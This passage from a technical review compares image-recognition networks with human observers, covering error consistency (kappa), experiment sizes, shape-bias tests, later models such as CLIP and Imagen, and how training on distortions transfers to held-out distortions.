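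For each condition, the simulation needed the kappa, the people's accuracy and the model's accuracy. The kappa came from Brain-Score and the people's accuracy from model-vs-human, but the model's accuracy was missing, and the other two numbers only limit it to a range. If people are right half the time and kappa is 0.2, for example, the model's accuracy can be anywhere from 10% to 90%. Klein and colleagues used the middle of the range, then repeated the analysis with the lowest possible accuracy, which gave the narrowest intervals.

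They also simulated a separate set of model answers for each person. A real model gives one set of answers, which is compared with every person's, so luck on some images can raise its kappa with several people at once. Simulating the sets separately averages out some of this shared luck, which may make the intervals too narrow.

CLIP came first again, but the intervals of the 30 models were so wide that any other model in the top ten could have been second. A developer whose model moves from eighth to fourth place on this measure has therefore learned very little. If Brain-Score kept every answer, as model-vs-human does for its human observers, anyone could test such a change directly.

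### Planning an experiment

Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, with an accuracy of about 75% and no more than 90%. The table shows why for two equally accurate observers with a true kappa of 0.5. Each entry is half the width of the 95% interval for kappa, calculated with the large-sample formula.

| Accuracy of both | 160 images | 400 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
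| 50% | ±0.13 | ±0.08 | ±0.05 |
| 75% | ±0.15 | ±0.10 | ±0.06 |
| 90% | ±0.22 | ±0.14 | ±0.09 |
| 95% | ±0.31 | ±0.19 | ±0.12 |

At 95% accuracy, each observer makes only about 50 errors even on 1,000 images, so the interval is nearly as wide as with 250 images at 75% accuracy. Very low accuracy causes the same problem because there are too few correct answers.

It is unclear whether the recommended 1,000 trials are for each condition or for the whole experiment. The difference matters in model-vs-human, where people often saw only 160 images at each distortion strength. Averaged over eight strengths, kappa is about as precise as it would be with 1,280 images at one strength, but the value for any single strength is much less precise. Measuring how agreement changes with blur takes about 1,000 images at each strength. At 2.2 seconds per trial, that is 37 minutes per strength, or about five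 hours per person for all eight. It also requires 8,000 photographs if nobody sees the same one twice.

Detecting small differences between models takes far more data. Suppose two models have kappas of 0.25 and 0.30 with the same person, at about 75% accuracy. If the random errors in the two values are unrelated, a study needs around 7,000 images to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing both models on the same images usually reduces this number, and so does averaging over several people. But by the same calculation, detecting a gap of 0.002, which is typical of models ranked next to each other in model-vs-human, would take millions of images.

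#### Should people be right 75% or 50% of the time?

The advice to aim for 75% protects against a different problem than the same paper's recommendation to use images that people get right half the time, so the two don't conflict.

At 50%, kappa means the same thing for every model. Suppose three models each copy a person's results on a fifth of the trials and respond independently on the rest.

| Model's accuracy | Kappa if the person is right 50% of the time | Kappa if the person is right 75% of the time |
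|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 75% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.25 |

With a person at 75%, the most accurate model seems more human-like than the least accurate one, though both copy equally often.

The main reason to aim for 75% accuracy is to keep observers engaged. People lose interest when they keep failing, and they then make errors unrelated to the image. With 16 possible answers, someone who is right half the time may be guessing on about half of the images, compared with about a quarter at 75% accuracy. The higher target still leaves enough errors to compare, but it doesn't improve precision, since the intervals in the table are slightly narrower at 50%.

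For ranking models whose accuracies range from 40% to 95%, the 50% target is better, perhaps with some easy trials to keep people motivated. If the models are all about as accurate as people, 75% is fine, because kappa is then close to the share of copied results. A study with enough photographs could include both difficulty levels and report them separately. A short pilot is enough to find the distortion strengths that produce them.

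### What resampling images leaves out

Bootstrapping the images shows how much a result depends on which photographs were in the test. It keeps the people, distortions and models fixed, so the confidence interval can be too narrow for claims about other people, distortions or models.

With the usual four observers in model-vs-human, an interval based on resampled images describes a model's agreement with those four people, and another four might agree with it more or less. Analysts can resample people too, but this works poorly with so few. Only 9% of draws would include all four, and when a draw includes the same person twice, the analyst has to leave out that person's perfect agreement with themselves. Counting pairs of people can also create false confidence because the pairs overlap. Ten people form 45 pairs, but each person belongs to nine of them, so one unusual observer affects a fifth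 of the pairs. With small groups, it is more honest to report each person's kappa separately.

Klein and colleagues ranked the models separately on each of the 17 sets of distorted images and compared the rankings. Some were similar and others were not. All the correlations between rankings were statistically significant, but with 52 models a correlation of just 0.27 is enough for significance. Anyone who tests the ranking by leaving out one set at a time should treat the three eidolon sets as one. Resampling the sets would give an interval, but its meaning is doubtful because the 17 distortions are not a random sample of all possible ones.

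Training starts from random settings, so two networks with the same design and training images can make different errors. *How to estimate noise ceilings for computational models of visual cortex* calls this a largely overlooked source of noise in comparisons between models and brains. It matters a great deal for claims about a method, such as "vision transformers make more human-like errors" or "training on noise improves agreement with people", but not for choosing between two finished models, since the networks tested are the ones that will be used. A single network per method can't support claims about the method, however many images it is tested on. The researcher has to train several copies from different random starts and check that the difference between methods is larger than the difference between copies.

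## Which models match human accuracy and which make human-like errors

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues ran 52 models on the 17 image sets of model-vs-human. Twenty-four were standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. The other 28 used many more training images, a different architecture, or a different training method. The changes that came with higher accuracy on distorted images were often not the ones that came with more human-like errors.

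### The 52 models of 2021

| Observer | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 72% | 0.43 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| SWSL (ResNeXt-101) | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.237 |
| BiT-M (ResNet-101) | 14 million | 67.2% | 0.252 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
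| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |

The human figures come from *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026), which later analyzed the same trials.

Only two models were more accurate than the average person: ViT-L, a vision transformer, and Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on images labelled by another network. Noisy Student was almost 40 percentage points more accurate than AlexNet, but its errors were hardly more human-like. Its high accuracy limits how large kappa can be, but not enough to explain why the difference was so small. If people were right 72% of the time and the model 83% in every condition, kappa could still reach 0.69.

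Noisy Student also had the highest observed consistency of all 52 models, at 0.764 compared with 0.758 for CLIP. Observed consistency is not corrected for chance. Based on that measure and accuracy alone, Noisy Student would seem to be the most human-like model in the study.

The review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) puts the error consistency of even the best of these models at about half the human level. ResNet-50 fits that estimate, but CLIP reached about two thirds of the human level, if that level is taken as 0.43.

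### Why accuracy predicts human-like errors on only five sets

These averages combine two patterns. On sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, shape–texture conflicts and blurred images, more accurate models made more human-like errors, and accuracy predicted error consistency almost perfectly. On the other 12 sets, the errors of more accurate models were no more human-like.

On the five sets, people were still more accurate than the models, while on the other 12 the best models had overtaken them. This difference could produce part of the pattern by itself, because kappa can only be high when two accuracies are close together. Greater accuracy therefore raises the maximum kappa for a model that is less accurate than people, and lowers it for one that is already more accurate. If people get 80% of the images right, a model with 40% accuracy can reach a kappa of at most 0.29, and one with 60%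 can reach at most 0.55. If people get 60% right, the maximum is 0.78 for a model with 70% accuracy and 0.29 for one with 90%.

These are only upper limits, because a model with the same accuracy as people could still fail on quite different images. On the sketches, CLIP and SWSL agreed with people more than with the standard networks, which no model had done before.

Another possible explanation is that all five sets remove fine surface detail or make it misleading, so a model has to use shape, as people do, to do well on them. But this doesn't account for the photographs restyled as paintings, which also have misleading surfaces but belong to the other 12 sets.

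### Data, architecture and training

Geirhos and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects of three factors. Training on more data than standard ImageNet had the clearest effect on both accuracy and error consistency. Transformers made somewhat more human-like errors than convolutional networks, but architecture had no overall effect on accuracy. ViT-S, the smallest transformer, was less accurate than six of the standard convolutional networks.

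The regression explained only about half of the variation between models, and it divided training sets into just ImageNet and anything larger. Only 12 models were in the larger group, six of them versions of BiT-M. Within that group, training on more images did not reliably lead to more human-like errors. BiT-M, trained on 14 million images, made more human-like errors than SWSL, trained on 940 million.

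The look of the training images also affects which errors a model makes. On edge drawings, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two different designs trained on the same photographs, had a kappa of 0.68 with each other. ResNet-50 had a kappa of only 0.10 with a second ResNet-50 that was trained on ImageNet photographs restyled as paintings. The group suggests that networks trained on the same images learn the same shortcuts, whatever their design. The effect was much weaker on silhouettes, where the two values were 0.71 and 0.67.

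#### Learning without labels

Eight of the models were self-supervised, meaning that they were trained mostly without labels. Many researchers hoped this would make models more human-like, since children don't need hundreds of labelled examples of each object. Five of the eight handled distorted images about as badly as ordinary ImageNet networks. The other three, all versions of SimCLR, did much better on noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering.

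SimCLR's training includes heavy image augmentation, which randomly crops, recolours and blurs the training images. To find out whether this explained SimCLR's robustness, the group tested networks trained with labels and the same augmentation. These networks recognised distorted images just as well, so the robustness comes from the augmentation and not from learning without labels.

#### Adversarial training

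Tiny changes to an image, often invisible to people, can fool a neural network when they are calculated to produce a wrong answer. Adversarial training adds such changes to the training images so that the network learns to answer correctly despite them. The study included five versions of ResNet-50 that differed in the size of the changes used in training.

| Size of the changes in training | Accuracy on distorted images | Error consistency with people |
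|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.5% | 0.178 |
| 0.5 | 55.1% | 0.203 |
| 1 | 54.7% | 0.224 |
| 3 | 53.0% | 0.239 |
| 5 | 50.1% | 0.240 |

The stronger the adversarial training, the more often the network classified the conflict pictures by shape. But beyond the mildest level of training, it became more vulnerable to ordinary distortions. Most strikingly, rotating images by 90 degrees cut its accuracy by 50%. Even so, its errors became more human-like, with error consistency rising by about a third from the first row to the last.

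### Why CLIP stood out

CLIP made the most human-like errors of the 52 models and was close to people in accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues tested three differences from a standard network as possible explanations: CLIP was trained on 400 million images, it learned from captions instead of category labels, and it was a transformer.

Noisy Student was trained on almost as many images as CLIP, but its errors were much less human-like. A large amount of data is therefore probably not enough by itself to make a model's errors human-like, though Noisy Student's labels came from another network and CLIP's came from the web.

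**Better labels.** About 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, and CLIP was not trained on them. The group had CLIP relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet images, then trained one new ResNet-50 on CLIP's best guess for each image and another on its probabilities for all the categories. Neither was clearly more robust or more human-like than an ordinary ResNet-50. Labelling errors are therefore unlikely to explain why CLIP is, but the test provides little evidence about the effect of captions, which can describe a scene in ways that a category label can't.

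Learning to match images with captions is not enough on its own to make a model robust. A version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 in place of the transformer did poorly on nearly all the distortions. The group concluded that this training helps in combination with a transformer, but they did not train a transformer on the same 400 million images without captions, which would have been the most direct test of what the captions add.

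### The shape–texture conflict test

Shape bias is the best-known number in this field. It comes from the conflict pictures, such as the cat with the skin of an elephant. Of the 1,280 pictures, 80 have a shape and a texture from the same category and drop out. For the others,

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Human shape bias averages about 96%, and the ten people tested ranged from 92% to 99%. ResNet-50's shape bias of 22% became the standard evidence that networks rely on texture.

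The shape bias formula ignores every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. A model that names the shape in 8% of the pictures and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does a model with 80% and 20%. A model can therefore improve its score just by getting worse at recognizing textures.

#### Shape bias and robustness can move in opposite directions

With adversarial training, shape bias rose while robustness fell. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reports several other cases of this.

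| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy on distorted images | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with added noise | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |
| CLIP with 80 prompts | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| CLIP with one prompt | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |

The last two rows describe the same trained model. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each category, such as "a bad photo of a dog". Averaging over 80 such texts made it much more accurate and lowered its shape bias by 23 percentage points, without changing how the model processes the image.

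Shape bias is also a poor predictor of how human-like a model's errors are. When Tuli and colleagues trained a ResNet further on augmented images, its shape bias increased, but its errors became less like people's.

#### Does the test measure shape and texture at all?

Recent critics go further and doubt that the pictures can reveal a preference. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture covers the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. People chose their answers by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have drawn their attention to shape. The background does seem to matter. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the background texture raises models' shape bias, even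 though the shape stays the same.

Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. They showed 800 photographs to 20 people for 200 milliseconds each, with category names instead of the icons. An older ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture. When the images were cut into a 6 by 6 grid and the pieces shuffled, the network kept 28% and people kept 76%. The group concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear. A ResNet-50 trained with a more modern procedure kept 62% on the shuffled images, so the weakness is not inherent to the architecture.

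But by the group's own measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the fine detail, while the shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape information. This imbalance must account for some of the difference between 80% and 28%. Most of the photographs were also ones that a ResNet-50 had recognized with high confidence, which may favour similar networks.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in the conflict pictures. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, people's answers agreed at 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. If many of the textures are hard to make out, a person may answer "cat" because the shape is all they can recognize, not because they prefer shape. The human figure of 96% would then partly reflect how hard the textures are to recognize.

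The same group built a new test with separate pictures for shapes and textures, and scored models by how high they ranked the correct answer among all their categories. ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 77% in the conflict pictures to 49% in the new test, which amounts to no preference. Adversarially trained networks, which seemed to rely strongly on shape in the conflict pictures, used shape no more than before.

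This test avoids the problem of unrecognizable textures, but it measures how well a model can use each cue alone, not which cue it relies on when cues conflict. The group also judged the test partly by whether it gave the results they expected from each training method, which doesn't support the test if those expectations are wrong.

Shape bias isn't always calculated the same way. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the median over categories unless it states otherwise, which can differ a good deal from the share of all answers. Developers who use shape bias should also report the numbers of shape, texture and other answers.

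### Scores since 2021

The table lists later results on all 17 sets. The human responses are still those from 2021, to images shown for 200 milliseconds, but the models received images of very different sizes.

| Observer | Published | Image size in pixels | Accuracy | Error consistency | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 224 | 72% | 0.43 | 96% |
| ViT-22B | 2023 | 384 | 80% | 0.26 | 87% |
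| Stable Diffusion | 2023 | 512 | 69% | 0.26 | 93% |
| Parti | 2023 | 256 | 58% | 0.23 | 92% |
| Imagen | 2023 | 64 | 71% | 0.31 | 99% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 2026 | 224 | 78% | 0.28 | 60% |
| The same, shrunk to 64 pixels and enlarged again | 2026 | 224 | 75% | 0.35 | 91% |
| The same, blurred | 2026 | 224 | 72% | 0.37 | 96% |

ViT-22B, a vision transformer from *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), was trained on about four billion images. It was more accurate than people, but its errors were no more human-like than those of the much smaller CLIP.

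#### Image generators as classifiers

Jaini and colleagues turned Stable Diffusion, Parti and Imagen, which generate images from written descriptions, into classifiers. For Stable Diffusion and Imagen, they added noise to the test image and had the model reconstruct it 16 times, each time with a different category in the description. They took the category whose reconstruction was closest to the test image as the model's answer. Parti needed no reconstruction because it can directly calculate how probable an image is for a given description.

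Imagen's errors were the most human-like at the time, and its shape bias was slightly above the human average. It matched people on blurred images, on which all the models of 2021 had failed, but did much worse than people on rotated and high-pass filtered images. One explanation for the similarity was that people also recognize objects with the help of an internal model that can generate images.

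Wolff and colleagues found a simpler explanation. The Imagen classifier works on images of 64 by 64 pixels, and shrinking an image that much blurs it. When they shrank the images for OpenCLIP, an ordinary CLIP-type classifier, its error consistency rose from 0.28 to 0.35, higher than Imagen's. Blurring the images slightly gave 0.37 and more than halved the remaining distance to people. Nearly all the other models they tested also became more human-like with some blur, until the blur became too strong.

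They think blur helps because human vision does something similar. The optics of the eye and the first stages of visual processing weaken fine detail, especially in a brief glimpse. A filter based on published measurements of human sensitivity for a 200-millisecond glimpse gave almost the same result as the best blur, 0.365. This match is important support for their explanation because they had chosen the blur strength by trying several on the benchmark itself. They also trained a filter directly on the benchmark's images and human responses, which reached 0.38. They held no images back for testing, so that figure is what a filter can reach on these images and may not carry over to new ones.

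Blurring the images also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78% to 72%, exactly the human level, and matching human accuracy by itself allows a higher error consistency (kappa). Removing coarse structure instead of fine detail lowered accuracy too and gave low error consistency, so lower accuracy alone doesn't make a model's errors more human-like. But those losses of accuracy were drastic, so the comparison can't separate the effect of seeing more as people do from the effect of being about as accurate as they are.

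#### How high could a model score?

Wolff and colleagues also calculated the best possible combinations of accuracy and error consistency. With these human responses, a model with 67% accuracy could reach an error consistency of 0.67, but a more accurate model could not reach that level.

The maximum is well above the 0.43 agreement between people because each person makes some errors that most others don't. A model that failed only on the images most people get wrong would agree with each person more than people agree with one another.

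#### Newer self-supervised and multimodal models

Kim and colleagues tested three sizes of DINOv2, a family of self-supervised models, on the conflict pictures. All three showed a significant shape bias, but only one of three OpenCLIP models did.

Published results for multimodal models, which answer questions about images in words, cover parts of the benchmark. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other commercial models agreed with people on silhouettes about as well as people agree with each other. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues tested models of that time, including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, on the conflict pictures by asking which of 16 options best described the image. The models' shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%. When the question was reworded, one model's shape bias varied between 49% and 72% with little effect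 on accuracy, so the score depends on the question as well as the model.

*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent open models, including Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and InternVL3.5. It used seven kinds of conflict other than shape–texture. In one of them, the coarse structure came from one object and the fine detail from another. People named the coarse object 79.5% of the time, while four of the models did so between 42% and 60% of the time. This fits the finding that blur makes models more human-like. But the people took part online, and sitting farther from the screen makes fine detail harder to see, which may have affected their answers.

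On accuracy alone, models have continued to overtake people, as Li and colleagues saw on LAION-C. In *When Machines Outshine Humans in Object Recognition, Benchmarking Dilemma*, Darvishi Bayazi and colleagues (2024) found that many recent models beat people on images with noise limited to certain levels of detail.

### How to read a score report

It is safest to start with the individual conditions and end with the average. The invented report below covers one model at three strengths of blur. The last column is the highest kappa that the two accuracies allow.

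| Blur | People right | Model right | Kappa, model and people | Kappa between people | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 95% | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Medium | 75% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Strong | 50% | 15% | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Average | 72% | 57% | 0.21 | 0.43 | – |

Accuracy comes first because it shows the conditions in which the model works. This model is more accurate than people under mild blur, less accurate under medium blur and close to useless under strong blur. These results may be all someone needs to choose a model for a camera that sometimes loses focus.

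Under medium blur, error consistency (kappa) is 0.30 between the model and people, compared with 0.50 between people. The model's accuracy would have allowed a kappa of up to 0.67, so this is the best evidence in the report that the model fails on different images from people. The mild condition is less informative because neither the model nor people make many errors. Under strong blur, kappa could not have exceeded 0.30, so the low value mostly reflects the model's inability to do the task, which is already clear from the accuracies.

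On average, the model is 15 points less accurate than people and has about half their error consistency, but neither average describes any of the three conditions well. A model with a steady, moderate weakness at every strength could have the same averages but would need a different remedy.

Results from two reports may not be comparable if they used different image sizes, prompts or software. Changing the prompts changed CLIP's accuracy by 16 percentage points, and a little blur changed OpenCLIP's error consistency by 0.09. Wolff and colleagues warn that Brain-Score shrinks the images by placing them on a grey background, so its error consistencies don't match those from model-vs-human. These differences are much larger than the gaps between neighbouring models in the 2021 ranking, which Klein and colleagues found too uncertain to interpret.

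## Training on distorted images and testing on new ones

The most direct way to use the human data is to find a distortion on which a model does worse than people, add it to the training images, and test again. If a model gets 15% of strongly blurred images right and people get 50%, its developer can train it on blurred photographs. Its score on blurred images will then almost certainly be much higher, but that score may be a poor guide to its accuracy on any other distortion.

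### The 2018 training experiments

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues trained 20 copies of ResNet-50 from scratch on photographs of the 16 everyday categories, about a fifth of the usual ImageNet training set. They used nine kinds of image: ordinary colour photographs, greyscale, low contrast, low-pass and high-pass filtering, phase noise, rotation, uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise. They distorted the images during training, at strengths drawn at random from those used in the test. They left out eidolons, which took too long to generate in such numbers.

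| Training images | Networks | Passes through the images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind | 9 | 100 | Much more accurate than people on that kind, with little or no benefit on most others |
| Half uniform noise, half one other kind | 9 | 200 | Better on the kinds in training and on a few others |
| All kinds except uniform noise or salt-and-pepper noise | 2 | 200 | High accuracy on the eight kinds in training, about 11% to 14% on the noise left out |

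A network trained on the missing noise got over 70% right, where chance was 6.25%, so the noisy images contained enough information and ResNet-50 could learn to use it. But training on the other kinds of image, including a similar-looking noise, hardly helped with the missing noise. Some networks trained on a single distortion did worse on other distortions than a network trained only on clear photographs.

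The second group's improvement may come mainly from longer training rather than from combining distortions. Its networks trained for twice as long as the first group's, and a network trained on uniform noise alone also improved when it got 200 passes instead of 100.

When tested on distortions they had trained on, the networks no longer favoured "bottle" or "dog". Their answers were spread almost as evenly as people's, even when many were wrong. But *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* describes a human pattern of many slight imbalances, and even networks that were more accurate than people still lacked it.

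### What a score on a familiar distortion is good for

A high score on a distortion seen in training no longer measures generalisation, but it may be all a developer needs. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos, 2026) describes separate models trained for missing pixels, noise and blur. Each model learned to turn a distorted image into the same internal features that an existing network produced from the clean one. The main test used the same type and strength of distortion as training. This is reasonable for a scanner with a known fault, for example, but it doesn't show how well the model would work if the scanner developed a different one.

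When a distortion is known in advance, adding it to a small share of the training images may be enough. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), networks trained without blur classified only about 20% of the most strongly blurred images correctly. Blurring 10% to 20% of the training images raised this to over 80%. Accuracy on clean images fell as the share of heavily blurred training images grew, so developers should also retest on clean images.

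### Holding some distortions back

To measure generalisation, developers have to keep some distortions out of training. They also need to separate the distortions they use to choose between versions of a model from those in the final test. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, recommend such a split, with distortions that look unlike each other. With the human data, the procedure could go like this:

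1. Compare the model with people in every condition and pick a weakness that is larger than the uncertainty in the scores. Suppose it is uniform noise.
2. Sort the distortions into families by how they look. Uniform, Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise belong together, whatever their formulas.
3. Give each family one job. For example, train on noise, use low contrast and phase noise for development, and save eidolons and rotation for the final test. Without human responses to the final distortions, there is nothing to compare the model's score with.
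4. Check the existing training program for random changes that resemble the development or final distortions. Many programs rotate images or change their contrast.
5. Train a control model for just as long, without the new distortion.
6. Make every choice with the development distortions. Then run the final test once, on photographs that neither model has trained on.
7. Report accuracy on clean images, training distortions, development distortions and final distortions separately.

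If a team changes its model again because of the final test result, the distortions in that test become development distortions, and the next final test needs new ones. Model-vs-human has only about eight families of distortions, so a team that keeps improving its model will soon need new human data.

Sometimes a useful training step overlaps with the test. In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026), the full training recipe included zooming out and changing the brightness, the same two changes used in the test. The researchers therefore trained a second version without those steps and based their conclusions about robustness on that version.

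#### How a leak inflates the gain

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 further with Gaussian noise and tested it on ImageNet-C. Three of its 15 distortions are types of noise, including Gaussian noise. They reported results with and without these three, and the middle row of the table can be calculated from the other two.

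| Test distortions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 39.2% | 49.4% | 10.2 |
| The 3 types of noise | 26.8% | 58.6% | 31.8 |
| The other 12 | 42.3% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

Anyone who saw only the first row would think the training helped with new distortions more than twice as much as it did. Over 60% of the total gain comes from a fifth of the test.

Leaving the exact test distortion out of training doesn't always make it new to the network. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on overlaid copies of an image, each slightly shifted. This looks like motion blur, and the networks became better at recognising motion-blurred images without having trained on any. In another experiment, a network could cope with a distortion even when only a tiny share of its training images contained it.

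To see how much such similarities matter, they made 30 new distortions and selected ten that were unlike those in ImageNet-C but about equally hard for an ordinary network. The table shows how much four training methods reduced the error rate, in percentage points.

| Training method | ImageNet-C | Ten unlike distortions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment (learned combinations of image changes) | 3.1 | 2.0 |
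| Photographs restyled as paintings | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian (square patches of noise) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix (random chains of changes, blended together) | 8.9 | 5.3 |

On ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian and AugMix seem equally good. On the distortions unlike those in ImageNet-C, AugMix kept more than half of its advantage and Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of it. Five robust models that didn't rely mainly on training with distorted images showed no consistent drop, so the new test was probably not just harder.

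Researchers still use splits that allow this kind of leak. *BIRD* (2025) describes training on 15 distortions and testing on four others, one from each of ImageNet-C's categories. The four include speckle noise and Gaussian blur, while the training set has three other kinds of noise and four other kinds of blur. Mintun and colleagues had warned that these four are too similar to the original 15 for this purpose.

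### Does the 2018 result still hold?

Training on one distortion can help with others more than the 2018 experiments suggested. But the benefit is usually much smaller for distortions that look different from the one used in training, and it is hard to predict.

Rusak and colleagues' gain of 4.8 points on distortions other than noise is the best-known challenge to the 2018 result, and accuracy on clean images barely fell, from 76.1% to 75.9%. They point out that the 2018 study used much stronger noise, but that can only be part of the explanation. Their best results came with a standard deviation of 0.5, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, and only three of the eight noise strengths in 2018 were higher, even allowing for the reduced contrast of the images. Rusak and colleagues also started with a network that could already recognise clear photographs, and they left half of the images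 in every training step clean. Either choice may have helped the network learn to handle noise without losing its ability to recognise objects.

Jang and Tong (2025), in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, also started with networks trained on clear photographs, then trained them further with Gaussian noise. The networks became much better on three other kinds of noise, including impulse noise, which closely resembles salt-and-pepper noise. So the 2018 failure to transfer between similar kinds of noise is not a general rule. The networks also improved on pixelated and JPEG-compressed images, but only slightly on blurred ones, and gained little on most of the 19 distortions tested.

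Training on blur seems to transfer better. Jang and Tong cite their earlier finding that networks trained on a mixture of clear and blurred images improved on 14 of the 19 distortions, including noise. This may be because blur forces a network to use coarse structure, which noise leaves largely intact.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on images that changed roughly as human vision does from birth to the age of 25. The images started blurred, pale and without faint detail, and gradually became normal. On images strongly distorted by noise, blur or weather effects, these networks were about twice as accurate as ordinary ones, though their training images contained no added noise, rain or snow. Simulating the development of contrast sensitivity, which at first removed the weaker wave patterns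 from each image, contributed most to this improvement. Blur and colour changes alone barely improved accuracy on images with noise or weather effects. When trained on a large dataset, the version tested in most detail was about four percentage points less accurate on clear images than an ordinary network.

It is less clear that the childlike order matters for robustness. When the group shuffled the stages, the networks relied less on shape, but the group describes this comparison for the shape–texture pictures, not for noise or weather. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) reports that a similar sequence, combined with continuous video, also made networks trained without labels more robust.

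Combining many kinds of augmentation raises scores further. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, combined computer-generated pictures, painting styles and random image changes, and reached 93.5% on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small distorted images. Not every combination helped. Broad training doesn't remove the need for unlike test distortions either. The strongest combination that Mintun and colleagues tested cut errors by 17.1 points on ImageNet-C, but by 9.4 on their new distortions. (Very large training sets have raised accuracy too, but they may already contain many of the test distortions.)

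In *Improving Artifact Robustness for CT Deep Learning Models Without Labeled Artifact Images* (2025), networks still learned each distortion of medical scans well but generally failed to transfer to others. The ordinary network was 38.7% accurate on scans with ring-shaped artefacts. Conventional augmentation without such rings raised accuracy to 48.6%, and letting the network adapt to unlabelled scans with rings raised it to 77.4%, but this adaptation did not improve accuracy on rotated scans.

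### What people and networks learn from practice

The main purpose of Jang and Tong's study was to compare how people and networks improve with practice. They mixed greyscale photographs with Gaussian noise:

image = w × photograph + (1 − w) × noise.

A picture with w = 0.2 is 20% photograph and 80% noise. The researchers measured each person's threshold before and after training. The threshold is the value of w at which the person named 57% of the objects correctly after a 200-millisecond glimpse. A lower threshold means the person can cope with more noise.

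Twenty people practised on 800 pictures from 16 categories, in four sessions of about an hour each. In each trial, an object slowly emerged from noise until the person stopped the sequence and named it. The person then marked the most helpful parts of the picture and received feedback. Thresholds fell significantly on a test with new photographs, so people had learned more than the individual pictures.

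Six convolutional networks were trained on the same 800 pictures. Before this training, they did far worse than people, but afterward their thresholds didn't differ significantly from those of the trained people. However, the networks went through the pictures 100 times, while people saw each one once.

A second experiment tested what people had learned. Sixteen people practised only on animals, and another 16 only on objects such as sofas and jeeps. Each group improved on the kind it had practised on, but not measurably on the other. People seem to have learned what that kind of thing looks like in heavy noise. If they had only become used to the task or learned to filter out Gaussian noise in general, they would probably have improved on both kinds.

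Ordinary networks improved on both kinds, though more on the one they had practised. Jang and Tong then gave fresh copies some training with mild noise on all 16 categories until they were about as good as people before practice. With heavy noise on only one kind, these networks improved mainly on that kind, as people had. (The networks chose among only the eight categories of the relevant kind, so their thresholds are not strictly comparable with people's.)

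To find out where the learning happened, the researchers trained only some layers of one network, VGG-19. Training the first four of its 19 layers improved its performance on both practised and unpractised kinds of object, while training the last seven improved it mostly on the practised kind. Jang and Tong infer that the early stages of human vision were well adapted to noise before the experiment, and that practice changed later stages.

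Human accuracy also depends on practice, so people who have had four hours of feedback on noisy images provide a different benchmark from people who have had a few practice trials on clear photographs.

### Have people been training all their lives?

Dodge and Karam objected that people have had a lifetime of practice with rain, fog and bad light. If so, the networks' poor transfer looks less surprising, because even a person who has never taken part in an experiment has experience with poor viewing conditions that a network trained only on clear photographs lacks.

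Geirhos and colleagues replied in 2018 that people can recognise objects at a carnival through a shower of confetti, even if they have never seen confetti before. But this example only rules out practice with the identical distortion. Someone who has often looked through falling snow has practised with something very similar, which would count as a leak by the standard of Mintun and colleagues.

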